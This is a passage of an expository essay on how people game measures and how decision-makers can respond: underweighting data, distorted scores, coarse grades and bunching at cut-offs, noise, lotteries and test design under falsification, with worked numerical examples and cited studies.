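At the fixed point the misallocation loss is zero, its minimum, so a small move away from that point adds very little of it. The information loss is not at a minimum there, and it falls steadily as β falls. Cutting β by 0.01 reduces the information loss by about 0.0064 and adds only about 0.0004 of misallocation loss. Cutting β by 0.02 roughly doubles the reduction but quadruples the added misallocation loss, to about 0.0015. Economists call this a first-order gain against a second-order loss. Further cuts eventually add as much misallocation loss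 as they remove information loss, which in this example happens at β = 0.59.

Frankel and Kartik prove that this pattern holds throughout their linear model. The best weight is always above zero, so the principal should never discard the data. It is also below every fixed point with a positive weight, and a regression on the resulting data would always give a larger weight. The usual statistical reason for shrinking a regression coefficient is that a small sample may give a misleadingly large estimate, but here the coefficient should be smaller even with unlimited data.

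The improvement in the example is modest: the best weight reduces the error by about 9% from its level at the fixed point. If the standard deviation of gaming ability doubles to 2, the fixed point is exactly 0.5, with an error of 0.5. The best weight is then 0.42, with an error of 0.46, which is about 8% lower. The gain can be far larger when agents with less of the trait are better at gaming, as when sellers of poor products are the ones who buy fake reviews. Frankel and Kartik find that with an almost perfect negative correlation between the trait and gaming ability, and the right amount of manipulability, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule has almost no error.

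A negative correlation also complicates the advice to rely on the measure less. If gaming is mild and weaker agents do most of it, it narrows the differences between scores, and the principal should weight the scores more heavily to compensate. The best weight can then exceed 1, the weight a naive principal would choose, but it is still below the fixed point.

### The temptation to use the data

The best rule in the example, a weight of 0.59, is hard for the principal to keep to. Once agents have responded to it, they have finished gaming, and she has unusually good data. A regression on that data gives a weight of 0.74, and switching to it before agents can react would reduce her error from 0.289 to 0.258. But if agents expect the switch, they game more from the start, and her error at 0.74 is 0.370, which is worse than at the fixed point of 0.68. Further revisions take her back to that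 point.

A principal who always does what is best with the data she has ends up with worse data. To get better data, she must be able to commit to the rule she announces. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a linear rule may help because it is simple and outsiders can check whether she followed it. If she promised only to apply "sound judgement" to the same data, agents would still expect her to use it fully.

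Competition makes the promise harder to keep. Suppose many small banks all give credit scores a weight of 0.59, and one of them moves to 0.74. That bank is too small to affect how borrowers behave, so its error falls and gaming doesn't increase. Every other bank has the same reason to move, and the market ends up at 0.68, where all of them judge borrowers less accurately than they did at 0.59. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction about competitive markets. They apply the same reasoning to colleges that use admission tests, and suggest that more competition between colleges may make admissions less accurate.

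Frankel and Kartik's advice to underuse data is more practical for a principal when people adapt to that principal's rule in particular, as they do with Google's search rankings, Amazon's product reviews or a government's rules on who is eligible for a benefit. In a competitive market, someone would have to coordinate the decision-makers, and Frankel and Kartik mention government intervention and collusion as two ways to do it. Their model measures only the accuracy of decisions, so it leaves out any other harm that collusion between banks or colleges could do.

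### A deliberately distorted score

A third party can sometimes provide the commitment that the decision-maker lacks. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) models an intermediary that combines several features of a borrower into one score. A lender sees only the score and uses it however it likes. The intermediary wants the lender's decisions to be accurate and, unlike the lender, can commit to a formula.

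Ball's main example is the FICO credit score, whose inputs include the length of a borrower's credit history and the share of available credit in use. Borrowers can reduce that share by spreading the same spending over more cards, which doesn't make them less likely to default. Ball compares the intermediary to Fair Isaac, the company behind the score, because lenders must use the score for many government-backed mortgages. The paper does not claim that Fair Isaac designs its formula as the model recommends.

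If the score used only one feature, x, distorting it would achieve nothing, because if the intermediary published half of x, the lender would double it. With two or more features, the lender can rescale the total but can't tell how much each feature contributed to it.

Suppose a borrower's quality is the sum of two independent traits, each with variance 1. Borrowers can game the measure of one trait, exactly as in the example above, but not the measure of the other. The table compares three arrangements.

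| Arrangement | Weight on the feature open to gaming | Weight on the other feature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features and cannot commit | 0.68 | 1 | 0.318 |
| Lender sees only the intermediary's best score | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.299 |
| Lender sees both features and can commit | 0.59 | 1 | 0.289 |

Publishing a score with the ideal weights of 0.59 and 1 wouldn't work, because the lender would discover that each extra point corresponds to about 1.08 points of quality and would scale the whole score up. This would restore some of the reward for gaming. The intermediary therefore gives the honest feature slightly more than its ideal weight, so that the score is correct on average and the lender has no reason to adjust it. The lender sees only this score. If it could see both features, it would give the manipulable one a weight of 0.72, and its decisions would be less accurate.

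In Ball's general model, too, the best score underweights some features to deter gaming and overweights others to keep the score correct on average. When the errors in the features are uncorrelated, the score underweights a feature more if people differ more in their ability to distort it, or if the undistorted feature is more closely connected to quality. The second effect arises because a very informative feature would otherwise carry a large weight and attract a lot of gaming.

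Ball's lender can't commit to giving a good measure little weight, so it would rather see a score that hides some of the information than see every feature. The distortion still has to be systematic, because Ball finds that among linear scores, adding a random element brings no further improvement.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Companies that automate decisions commonly keep their rules secret and retrain them when people's behaviour changes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated the retraining with three behaviours, of which the most informative was also the easiest to fake. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 when nobody responded to it and 3,961 once people did. The next rule, trained on both the old and new data, still had an error of 626 when people responded to it. The error then fell to 4.4 by the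 third retraining and 1.96 by the thousandth. When each retraining used only the latest data, the weight on the easily faked behaviour never stopped swinging between high and low.

This simulation was chosen to show how badly retraining can fail, so its numbers are not typical. A rule designed from the start to allow for gaming had an error of 1.94. This is hardly better than the thousandth retrained rule, but it avoids the terrible decisions made during retraining.

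Their method fits the rule to how people will behave once the rule applies to them. For each candidate set of weights, it predicts how far each person would shift each behaviour, given how hard that behaviour is for them to change. It then chooses the weights that are most accurate after those shifts, which moves weight away from behaviours that are easy to fake. LASSO, a standard technique that shrinks weights and drops weak predictors, can do the opposite, because it drops the behaviour that is less informative in the original data even if people can't fake it.

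The method requires an estimate of how hard it is for people to change each behaviour, which the researchers measured in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a smartphone app that recorded participants' phone use, modelled on the "digital credit" apps that set loan limits from such data. According to their online appendix of 2026, they recruited adults with smartphones through a research centre in Nairobi and sent each of them a randomly chosen challenge every week. In control weeks, participants received 50 Kenyan shillings and had no incentive to change their behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text message sent in the evening, up to 1,000 shillings.

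The responses showed that people could change the number of texts they sent more easily than the number of calls they made, and outgoing communications more easily than incoming ones. Simple quantities, such as the average length of a call, were easier to change than complex ones, such as how much that length varied. People also differed widely in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour, and those who described themselves as good with technology found it easier. Frankel and Kartik's model represents these differences between people as variation in γ, which makes the measure less informative.

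In the final phase, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly varied whether payments followed a standard LASSO rule or the rule that accounted for gaming. They also randomly varied whether participants knew only what the app was guessing or also received the formula in plain language and a screen with sliders that calculated their payment for different amounts of each behaviour.

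The robust rules, which accounted for gaming, were more accurate on average than the standard rules. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the study, reports that disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the robust rules by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The robust approach removed an estimated 59% of the loss from disclosure, but this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 18.7 points.

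The benefit of the robust rule varied with what the app was predicting. For income, the researchers' estimated model of behaviour predicts that disclosing the formula raises the typical error of a standard rule from $3.57 to $3.88, and that of a robust rule only from $3.58 to $3.59. When participants don't know the formula, the robust rule's typical error is therefore only one cent higher. For intelligence, the model predicts almost no difference between the two kinds of rule, whether or not the formula is disclosed. These figures come from the model rather than from the payments in the experiment.

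The experiment supports only part of the argument for relying less on a measure. It compared the robust rule with a naive one trained on data from before anyone had a reason to game. The result shows that a principal can do better by anticipating gaming, but not that a committed rule beats one that has settled at a fixed point after repeated retraining. The robust rule shifts weight between behaviours as well as reducing it overall. Participants were also openly invited to change their behaviour for money, whereas a real borrower might worry that a lender would treat sudden changes as fraud.

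### Where the result fails or reverses

Gaming doesn't always make a measure less informative. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, people with more of the valued trait can produce a high score more easily. If nothing else affects how easily they can do so, people with more of the trait choose higher scores, and the principal can work out each person's trait exactly. The effort may be wasted, but weakening the incentive can't make her decisions more accurate. Frankel and Kartik's result requires agents to differ in a second way that affects their scores for reasons unrelated to the trait.

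When agents differ in this way, information can be lost even without assuming that everyone follows linear strategies. Ball shows that if people's abilities to distort each feature vary independently enough, no equilibrium fully reveals their traits to a lender who sees every feature. A principal can usually do better with a nonlinear rule than with the best linear one, but it is harder to determine how the two should differ. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) studies a much wider class of rules, in which the principal can randomise and ask agents to report what they know about themselves, and gives conditions under which she loses nothing by relying on scores alone.

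A measure can also lose information when agents are equally able to game it, if its scale has an upper limit. If everyone studies for a test and many get full marks, the examiner can't tell those students apart, even if all had equal access to coaching. Frankel and Kartik find that a flatter rule still improves accuracy in a simple model of this kind.

The result can reverse when the principal values gaming ability itself. For example, a student who is good at preparing for tests may also be good at preparing for university exams. Suppose the college wants to match its decision to (1 − κ)η + κγ, where κ is the weight on gaming ability. With no correlation and m = 1, Frankel and Kartik's formula implies that the college should still rely on the test less than at the fixed point if κ is below about 0.38. If κ is higher, the college should rely on the test more than at the fixed point, because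 stronger incentives make the scores more informative about γ. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that manipulation can improve predictions when the people who manipulate most easily are the ones the principal is looking for.

She may also value the higher score for its own sake, for example when x is the output of a trial project or when studying for a test teaches students something useful. In the worked example, let the average gaming ability be 1 rather than 0, and suppose each unit by which agents raise their scores is worth v to the principal. She now minimises

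(1 − β)² + β⁴ − vβ.

The fixed point stays at 0.68 whatever the value of v, because once the data arrive she wants only to match her decision to the trait. When v is above about 0.64, the best weight is higher than 0.68, so she must commit to using the data more heavily than she will later want to, whereas she must commit to using them less heavily when the extra effort is worthless.

The principal has more reason to choose a low weight if she also cares about what gaming costs the agents. With an average gaming ability of 1, that cost is β²/2 per agent. If she adds it in full to her squared error, the best weight falls from 0.59 to 0.5. Unlike a company that cares only about its own decisions, a government deciding who qualifies for a benefit has this reason to set the weight below the most accurate one.

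When the decision is yes or no, relying less on the evidence can mean either a stricter or a more lenient standard. Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun (2021), in *Testing under Information Manipulation*, study a decision-maker who commits to a standard of evidence to discourage weak candidates from improving their results and encourage strong ones to do so. If the standard mainly affects weak candidates, it should favour her prior belief, so she should demand more evidence than she would want to once the results are in when most candidates are weak, and less when most are strong. If the standard mainly affects strong candidates, both recommendations reverse.

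## Do coarse grades reduce gaming or move it to the cut-offs?

A principal can use a coarse measure that records only the band a score falls in, such as pass or fail, or a letter from A to F. An agent in the middle of a band then has no reason to fake an extra point, but an agent just below a cut-off may gain a great deal from one.

### A pass mark and a piece rate

Suppose agents' scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 without gaming. Gaming that raises a score by d points costs the agent d² and is worth nothing to the principal. She can pay either a bonus of 100 for reaching 50 or 1 per point. Both schemes pay 100 more for a score of 100 than for a score of 0.

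With a pass mark of 50, an agent who is d points short games if d² is at most 100. Agents up to 10 points short therefore raise their scores to exactly 50, and nobody else games. These agents are a tenth of all agents and add 5 points each on average, so average inflation across all agents is 0.5 points.

Under linear pay, each agent adds d points, stopping when the marginal cost of gaming, 2d, equals the pay rate of 1 per point. Everyone therefore adds half a point, so average inflation is again 0.5.

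Under linear pay, inflating the score by half a point costs each agent 0.25. Under the pass mark, an agent who is 10 points short spends 100 to pass, and those who game spend 33.3 on average. The average over all agents is 3.33, more than 13 times the cost under linear pay. Each extra point is harder to fake than the one before, so a given amount of inflation costs least when it is spread evenly across agents.

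In this example, coarse grades alone move the gaming from everyone to the agents just below the cut-off and make it more wasteful, without reducing average inflation. A smaller bonus does reduce inflation. With a bonus of 25, only agents up to 5 points below the cut-off will game, so average inflation falls to 0.125 and the average cost of gaming falls to 0.42.

The pass mark also loses information that linear pay preserves. Under linear pay, everyone adds half a point, so the principal can subtract it and recover every natural score. Under the pass mark, agents with natural scores of 41 and 49 both end up with 50, and a sixth of those who pass would have failed without gaming.

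Average inflation is equal under the two schemes only because of the assumptions about costs and scores, and other assumptions can favour either scheme. Coarse measures can work well when each agent can fake only a little. Suppose nobody can add more than half a point, perhaps because a marker has discretion only over rounding. Everyone still adds half a point under linear pay, but under the pass mark only the 0.5% of agents who are no more than half a point below 50 can benefit, so average inflation almost disappears.

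Now suppose there is no such limit and each faked point costs the agent 2. Nobody will game for a reward of 1 per point, but a bonus of 100 for passing makes it worthwhile to fake up to 50 points. That is enough to give a pass to every agent who would otherwise have failed.

### Why coarse grades might help anyway

The best-known economic arguments for coarse grades address problems other than gaming. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) models students who care mainly about their rank in the class. Each student chooses how hard to work, and his score depends partly on chance. In this model, coarse grades often motivate students better than exact scores do.

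Coarse grades can give a strong student a reason to work when exact scores would not. Suppose, for simplicity, that chance doesn't affect scores. A strong student scores 80 if he shirks and 90 if he works, while a weak student never scores above 60. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student comes first either way, so he has no reason to work. If she instead gives an A for 85 or more and a B for everything else, he must work to finish ahead of the weak student.

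Dubey and Geanakoplos find that when students' abilities differ widely, the best scheme based on absolute scores is always coarse, and it awards fewer A's than there are top students so that they compete with one another. When students have similar abilities, whether coarse grades are best depends on how effort changes the distribution of scores. In both cases, fixed score thresholds work better than grading on a curve if students' scores are independent of one another.

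A teacher can use this argument only if studying is the main way to get a higher score. In the simplified case, the strong student could also fake five points instead of studying. With exact scores he had no reason to cheat, because he was already first. The chance of an A gives him a reason to study, but it also makes cheating worthwhile.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) study disclosure in *Coarse Grades*. They ask why certifiers often measure product quality precisely but publish only a seal of approval. In their model, each firm knows its product's quality and can't change it, and applying for certification is costly. The certifier measures quality perfectly and wants the public's estimates to be as accurate as possible.

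Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a firm's payoff is the public's estimate of its quality, minus 40 if it applies for certification. If the certifier publishes exact results, only firms with quality of at least 80 apply. A firm at 70 would get 70 − 40 = 30 by applying, but it gets 40 by staying out, because the public estimates its quality as the average of all firms below 80.

With a pass mark of 50, more firms apply. Firms that pass have an average quality of 75 and the rest average 25, so passing raises the public's estimate of a firm by 50. That is more than the cost of applying, so every firm above 50 applies. The certifier can do better still with Harbaugh and Rasmusen's "honors" scheme, which gives a plain pass to firms from 40 to 80 and publishes exact results for those above 80.

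| Scheme | Firms that apply | Average squared error of public estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | none | 833 |
| Exact results | 20% | 427 |
| Pass mark at 50 | 50% | 208 |
| Pass at 40, exact results from 80 | 60% | 107 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never the most informative choice in their model, and that the best scheme is always either pass-fail or honors. These schemes are more informative because mediocre firms are willing to apply if the public will group them with better ones, and the information gained about these firms outweighs the detail lost about the others.

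The labels they examined fit this explanation. Of 174 voluntary labels from OECD countries with available grading data, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels gave fine or exact grades, as the theory predicts, because a government that can compel firms to take part does not need to attract them. However, the sample includes only five mandatory labels, and they may differ from voluntary ones in other ways.

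Firms cannot game the grades in this model because quality is fixed and the certifier measures it perfectly. If they could cheat, both coarse schemes would give some of them a reason to do so. Under the pass mark, a firm at 49 would gain 10 by faking a pass, even after paying to apply. Under the honors scheme, a firm at 79 could raise its estimate from 60 to 80 by faking one point.

### Evidence of bunching at thresholds

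If agents game a cut-off, too few scores should fall just below it and too many at or just above it. Economists call this bunching. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues looked for it in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, which studies the Regents exams that students in New York must pass to finish high school. The exams are scored from 0 to 100. During most of the period studied, students needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects to earn a Regents diploma. Earlier, 55 had been enough for a lesser "local" diploma. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams.

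The researchers used 1,629,910 core exams taken in New York City from 2003–04 to 2009–10. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of students at each score, leaving out scores close to the cut-offs at 55 and 65, and used it to estimate how many students would have received those scores without manipulation. They estimated that teachers had inflated 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cut-off, or about 6% of all exams.

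Students could not have produced this pattern by aiming for a pass, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores. Markers could produce it easily, since one more point on an essay typically added about four points to the final English score, enough to turn a 63 into a 67. In mathematics and science, official rules required a second marking of papers that scored between 60 and 64.

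In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers just below the cut-offs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 marking moved to a small number of sites, where teachers from other schools did it, and manipulation disappeared. The cut-offs remained, so a step in the reward does not lead to gaming if those who want to move a score across it cannot.

Teachers inflated the scores, but the reward for reaching the cut-off went to their students. Dee and colleagues found that neither school accountability nor performance pay explained the inflation, and concluded that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. An inflated score raised a student's probability of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. But it lowered the probability of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points, apparently because students who should have failed moved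 on without a solid grounding in the subject.

Time limits, such as the end of a bonus period, also create cut-offs. Ederer and colleagues cite three studies of businesses in which agents distorted the timing of their decisions. In the earliest, Oyer (1998) studied the pay of salespeople and executives, which often rises in steps or at a changing rate as revenue grows. He found that manufacturers sold more at the end of their financial year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle, even after he allowed for the ordinary business calendar.

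Higher sales at the end of the year could reflect harder work, price cuts or deals moved from one year to the next. Not all of the increase is necessarily gaming, and total sales may be higher than they would be without a target. The other two studies are of enterprise software vendors (Larkin, 2014) and airlines (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2015). If an airline's public record counts only flights more than 15 minutes late, saving two minutes improves the record when a flight is 16 minutes late but not when it is an hour late, though passengers benefit just as much in both cases.

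Cut-offs can also misdirect effort even when nobody falsifies results. Neal and Schanzenbach, cited by Dee and colleagues, found that some teachers concentrate on students near a performance threshold. This leaves them less time for students far below the threshold or safely above it.

The bunching evidence shows where agents respond to a step in the reward, but not whether a smoother reward would have produced less gaming overall. Under linear pay, everyone might inflate their scores by a similar amount, which would leave no gap or spike in the scores.

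### Number, position and size

A principal who uses bands has to choose how many cut-offs to set, where to put them and how much reward to attach to each. In the pass-mark example, she could divide the reward of 100 equally among several evenly spaced cut-offs.

| Cut-offs | Reward at each | Agents who game | Average inflation | Average cost of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 0.5 | 3.33 |
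| 4 | 25 | 20% | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 32% | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| None (linear pay) | 1 per point | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Adding cut-offs reduces the total effort spent on gaming because agents add fewer points at each one, but it also leads more agents to game. A principal who mainly wants to avoid wasted effort should therefore prefer many small steps, while one who must investigate every case of cheating may prefer a single large step.

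The best position for a cut-off is where few agents have natural scores just below it. If only 2% of agents, rather than 10%, had natural scores in the ten points below the cut-off, average inflation would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and the average cost from 3.33 to 0.67. A principal who knows the distribution of scores can look for a range with few agents, although more may end up there if agents learn where the cut-off is and change how they work.

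She can also raise the mark to allow for gaming. If she wants to pass everyone with a natural score of at least 50, she can set the mark at 60. Agents from 50 to 60 then add the points they need, and everyone below 50 fails. Every decision is correct, but gaming still costs 3.33 per agent, and that cost now falls on agents who deserve to pass.

This correction fails when agents differ in their ability to game, which is also what causes information loss in Frankel and Kartik's model. Suppose half the agents at every level can game as before and the other half can't game at all. With the mark at 50, 5% of all agents pass when they should fail. With the mark at 60, 5% fail when they should pass. With the mark at 55, 2.5% make it through wrongly and 2.5% fail wrongly. Moving the mark from 50 to 60 therefore changes which agents are misclassified, but the total stays at 5%.

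The larger the jump in reward at a cut-off, the further agents will go to cross it. The Regents exams offer some evidence of this. Bunching at 55 shrank as that score became less important for graduation. Dee and colleagues also found only a little manipulation around 75 and 85, which some public colleges and high schools used for admission to courses or for credit.

Large jumps in pay at a cut-off are also risky when the principal knows little about her agents. Mirrlees's scheme of a flat wage and a harsh punishment is an extreme case. In a passage that Ederer and colleagues quote, Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that designing it requires very precise knowledge of the agent's preferences, his beliefs and the technology he controls. Small mistakes about these can make the scheme perform badly. Random error in the score would make expected pay rise more gradually around the cut-off, but it would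 also expose agents to more risk.

The principal cannot always choose the size of the jump in treatment at the cut-off. Suppose she sees only who passed, and treats each agent according to the average natural score of his group. In the example, passing then improves an agent's treatment by 50 points, wherever the dividing line between the groups falls. Agents up to about 7 points short will game, wasting effort worth 1.18 on average across all agents. If she saw exact scores, she could subtract half a point from each and judge everyone correctly, and the wasted effort would average 0.25. The pass mark lowers average inflation from 0.5 points to 0.25, but gaming wastes more effort and she knows less about each agent.

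Even if pay or promotion depends only on bands, it helps to keep the exact scores for audits. Dee and colleagues could detect the manipulation in New York because the city had recorded each student's score. Pass/fail records would have shown a higher pass rate, but not that teachers had raised failing students' scores to a pass.

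## When does noise in a measure weaken gaming?

Random error in a measure does not in itself discourage gaming. In the pass-mark example, when the principal instead paid 1 per point, every agent faked half a point. Suppose each score also includes a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A faked point still adds 1 to an agent's pay, so every agent still fakes half a point.

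The noise makes pay riskier, so each agent needs an extra 50r to accept the risk, by the earlier formula for the risk premium. Even if r is only 0.01, the extra pay is 0.5, twice what gaming costs him.

A principal who can reset the rate will lower it once the measure is noisy, and the lower rate reduces gaming. In the earlier model of faking, with γ = 1 and h = 0, noise with rσ² = 2 cuts the best rate from 0.5 to 0.25 and the surplus from 0.25 to 0.125. If she instead cut the rate to 0.25 and kept the exact measure, the surplus would be 0.1875. Under linear pay, noise can help only if something stops her from choosing a low rate directly.

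### Noise and reputation

In many jobs, nobody chooses the rate. Holmström's career-concerns model, published in its best-known form in 1999, describes a worker who earns no bonus but whose future wage depends on how talented employers think he is. In a simplified version, employers see

x = η + a + ε,

where η is his talent, with variance v, a is his effort, which costs him a²/2, and ε is noise with variance σ². Talent and noise are normally distributed. Employers can work out how hard someone in his position will try, so they subtract that amount from x and are left with η + ε. Talent accounts for a fraction

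w = v/(v + σ²)

of the variation in this sum, and luck accounts for the rest. Their best estimate of his talent therefore rises by w for each extra unit of x.

If his next wage equals that estimate, an extra unit of effort earns him w, so he chooses a = w. On average he gains nothing from this effort, because employers expect it, but if he worked less they would mistake the lower result for a lack of talent. The table uses v = 1.

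| Variance of noise σ² | Weight w (also effort) | Cost of effort | Average squared error in estimated talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.9 |

Effort falls as noise rises, even though no one is averse to risk. Whether this is good depends on what the effort consists of. If it is useful work worth 1 per unit, the exact measure leads to the right amount of effort, and any noise does harm. If it is only for show, noise with a variance of 1 saves 0.375 of wasted effort per worker but makes employers' estimates worse.

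Employers could achieve the same saving with less error if they could commit to giving an exact measure a low weight. With a promised weight of 0.5, effort would also be 0.5, but the average squared error would be 0.25 rather than 0.5. Like the competing banks, employers who compete for workers can't keep such a promise. They don't need to make one when the measure is noisy, because a low weight is then the best use of the evidence.

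Poor information weakens incentives in the career-concerns model, but Jacques Crémer's 1995 paper on arm's-length relationships explains how it can strengthen them by making a threat more credible. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss anyone who performs badly. If she can easily find out that a worker is able despite a bad result, she will want to keep him, and a worker who knows this has less reason to try. An employer who stays at a distance sees only the bad result, so she is more likely to carry out the threat. A principal therefore needs to know which promise she wants to make before she gives up information.

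Daron Acemoglu, Michael Kremer and Atif Mian applied career concerns to wasteful signalling in a 2008 paper on markets, firms and governments. A teacher, for example, can impress future employers by teaching well or by drilling pupils for a test, and competition for talent can make both incentives too strong. A firm can weaken these incentives by having people work in teams, so that outsiders see a joint result and can't tell what each person contributed. But a firm may also want to advertise its own quality, which gives it a reason to restore strong incentives. Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian argue that a government may be better placed to keep incentives weak.

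### Does noise make decisions more accurate?

In these models all agents are equally good at gaming, so gaming wastes effort without misleading anyone. In the worked example of Frankel and Kartik's model, agents differ in gaming ability, and a principal who can't commit settles at a weight of 0.68, with an error of 0.318, although a weight of 0.59 would be better. Noise looks like a way to reach the better weight, since adding random error with a variance of 0.25 to the measure lowers the weight the principal settles at to 0.61.

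Her error nevertheless rises to 0.386. In this example the error at a fixed point always equals 1 − β, so any noise that lowers the weight also makes her decisions worse. Agents game less, but the noise adds more error than the reduction in gaming removes. This is consistent with Ball's finding that a random element doesn't improve a well-designed linear score.

Noise can, however, reduce the error when agents with less of the trait are better at gaming. With a correlation of −0.9 between the trait and gaming ability, and everything else as before, the fixed-point weight is 0.92 and the error is 0.84, so the data are nearly useless. Noise with a variance of 0.5 lowers the weight to 0.59 and the error to 0.72, because gaming had hidden most of the natural differences between agents and weaker incentives make them visible again. Commitment to the best weight would still do much better, with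 an error of 0.54.

### Noise at a cut-off

Noise works differently when the reward jumps at a pass mark, because it directly changes how much an agent gains by faking a point. In the pass-mark example, where a score of 50 earns an agent 100, the average cost of gaming without noise is 3.33.

If each score now includes normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, an agent can no longer guarantee a pass and can only improve his chances. An extra point helps most when an agent is already at the mark, but even then it raises his probability of passing by only about 4 percentage points, which is worth 4. He adds points until the marginal cost, 2d, equals that gain, so nobody adds more than about 2 points. Agents well below the mark add less because they would probably fail anyway, while some above it now add a little in case the error pulls their score below the mark.

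Average inflation stays at about 0.5 points. The probability of passing still rises from almost 0 at the bottom of the scale to almost 1 at the top, so the average reward for an extra point, taken over all agents, is the same as under linear pay. But because the inflation now consists of many small additions, its average cost falls to about 0.7.

With the pass mark left at 50, the noisy test leads to slightly fewer wrong decisions than the exact test. About 5% of all agents pass when they should fail and 3% fail when they should pass, compared with 10% who pass wrongly on the exact test. Noise becomes a disadvantage once the principal adjusts the pass mark to allow for gaming, because she can then eliminate every error on the exact test but not the errors caused by luck on the noisy one. Each pass mark in the table minimises wrong decisions.

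| Standard deviation of noise | Pass mark | Most points anyone adds | Average cost of gaming | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 3.33 | 0% |
| 5 | 54 | 4 | 1.41 | 4% |
| 10 | 52 | 2 | 0.71 | 8% |
| 20 | 51 | 1 | 0.35 | 16% |

Doubling the noise halves the loss from gaming but doubles the number of wrong decisions. Linear pay would preserve all the information and reduce the loss to 0.25, lower than under any of these schemes. Noise is therefore worth considering mainly when the decision has to be yes or no.

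Noise can stop gaming altogether if even the first faked point costs the agent something. Suppose each faked point costs 2. With an exact pass mark of 50, everyone who would otherwise fail fakes enough points to pass, and half the decisions are wrong. If the measure has noise with a standard deviation of 20, a faked point never raises the chance of passing by more than 2 percentage points. That increase is worth slightly less than 2 to the agent, so nobody fakes any points, and about 16% of decisions are wrong.

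An exact pass mark of 100 would also work in this case, since only agents with natural scores of at least 50 would find it worthwhile to reach it. Every decision would be correct, but the deserving agents' faking would waste an average of 25 per agent, counting all agents. If faking cost only 1 per point, this pass mark would fail too, because almost everyone would find it worthwhile to reach 100 and the scale goes no higher.

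### Deciding by lottery

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that randomness can help when a stricter standard is not enough. In their simplest example, half of the applicants are unqualified and score 1, and the other half are qualified and score 2. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the principal accepts only those who score 2, the unqualified applicants all raise their scores, so she accepts everyone and is right half the time. She is also right half the time if she rejects everyone, and no other fixed rule does better.

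She can instead accept every 2 and accept each 1 with a probability of one half. An applicant with a 1 would gain only 0.5 by faking and lose 0.5 in doing so, so he has no reason to fake. All the qualified applicants get in, half of the unqualified ones do too, and her accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

This rule is difficult to keep to. Once the applicants have reported their true scores, the principal would like to reject everyone with a 1 and always be right. If applicants foresee that, they fake their scores, and her accuracy falls back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that in their setting, where a higher score is always a better sign and lowering a score is free, the principal will want to abandon any lottery that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. The law may also require her to treat identical applicants identically.

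Noise in the scores solves both problems in the example. Suppose a true 2 always shows up as a 2, but a true 1 shows up as a 2 half the time. The principal accepts everyone who shows a 2, without a lottery. A true 1 already has an even chance of acceptance, so faking is again not worthwhile, and the principal's accuracy is 75%. She would not want to change the rule afterwards, because two thirds of those who show a 2 are qualified and none of those who show a 1 are. Braverman and Garg suggest that a policymaker could create such noise by restricting what kinds of information institutions may see, which is easier to enforce than a promise to ignore information they already have.

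The paper also examines fairness between two equally qualified groups, one of which finds manipulation easier. With exact scores, a single cut-off suits the larger group better, so the principal judges the smaller group less accurately, whichever group finds manipulation easier. With enough noise, nobody in either group manipulates, and the principal judges both equally well.

Such noise can also raise her overall accuracy. In their numerical example, the two groups are the same size and one faces ten times the manipulation costs of the other. Their formulas imply that the best exact cut-off achieves about 88% of the improvement over rejecting everyone that she could achieve if nobody manipulated, and the noisy scores achieve about 91%. The gain is small, and they present it as an example rather than a general result.

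### The best test when agents can falsify it

A principal who can design the whole test has more options than adding the same noise to every score. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, look for the best test when an agent can secretly falsify what goes into it. One of their examples is vehicle emissions, where manufacturers have installed "defeat devices" that lower emissions only during testing. The regulator wants to approve exactly the cars that meet the legal standard, while the manufacturer wants every car approved.

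Their best test sets a stricter standard than the law. Manufacturers whose cars comply with the law but fall short of this standard then falsify their results to reach it, as the regulator intends. Falsification costs more for cars that break the law because they are further from the standard. If it costs too much, the test perfectly separates cars that comply from cars that don't without any randomness, as a pass mark of 60 did in the earlier example.

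If falsification is cheaper, manufacturers could profitably falsify some illegal cars' results to meet even the strictest standard available. The regulator then gives those cars a small chance of approval when the manufacturer tests them honestly, just large enough that falsifying isn't worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, cars are spread evenly from 3 units below the legal standard to 2 above it. Falsifying by D units costs γD/(1 + D), and approval is worth 1. The paper's formulas give the following results.

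| Cost scale γ | Standard used in the test | Approval of legal cars | Approval of a car just below the legal standard | Approval of a car 1 unit below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 above the law | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 above the law | 100% | 13% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2 above the law | 80% | 13% | 5% |

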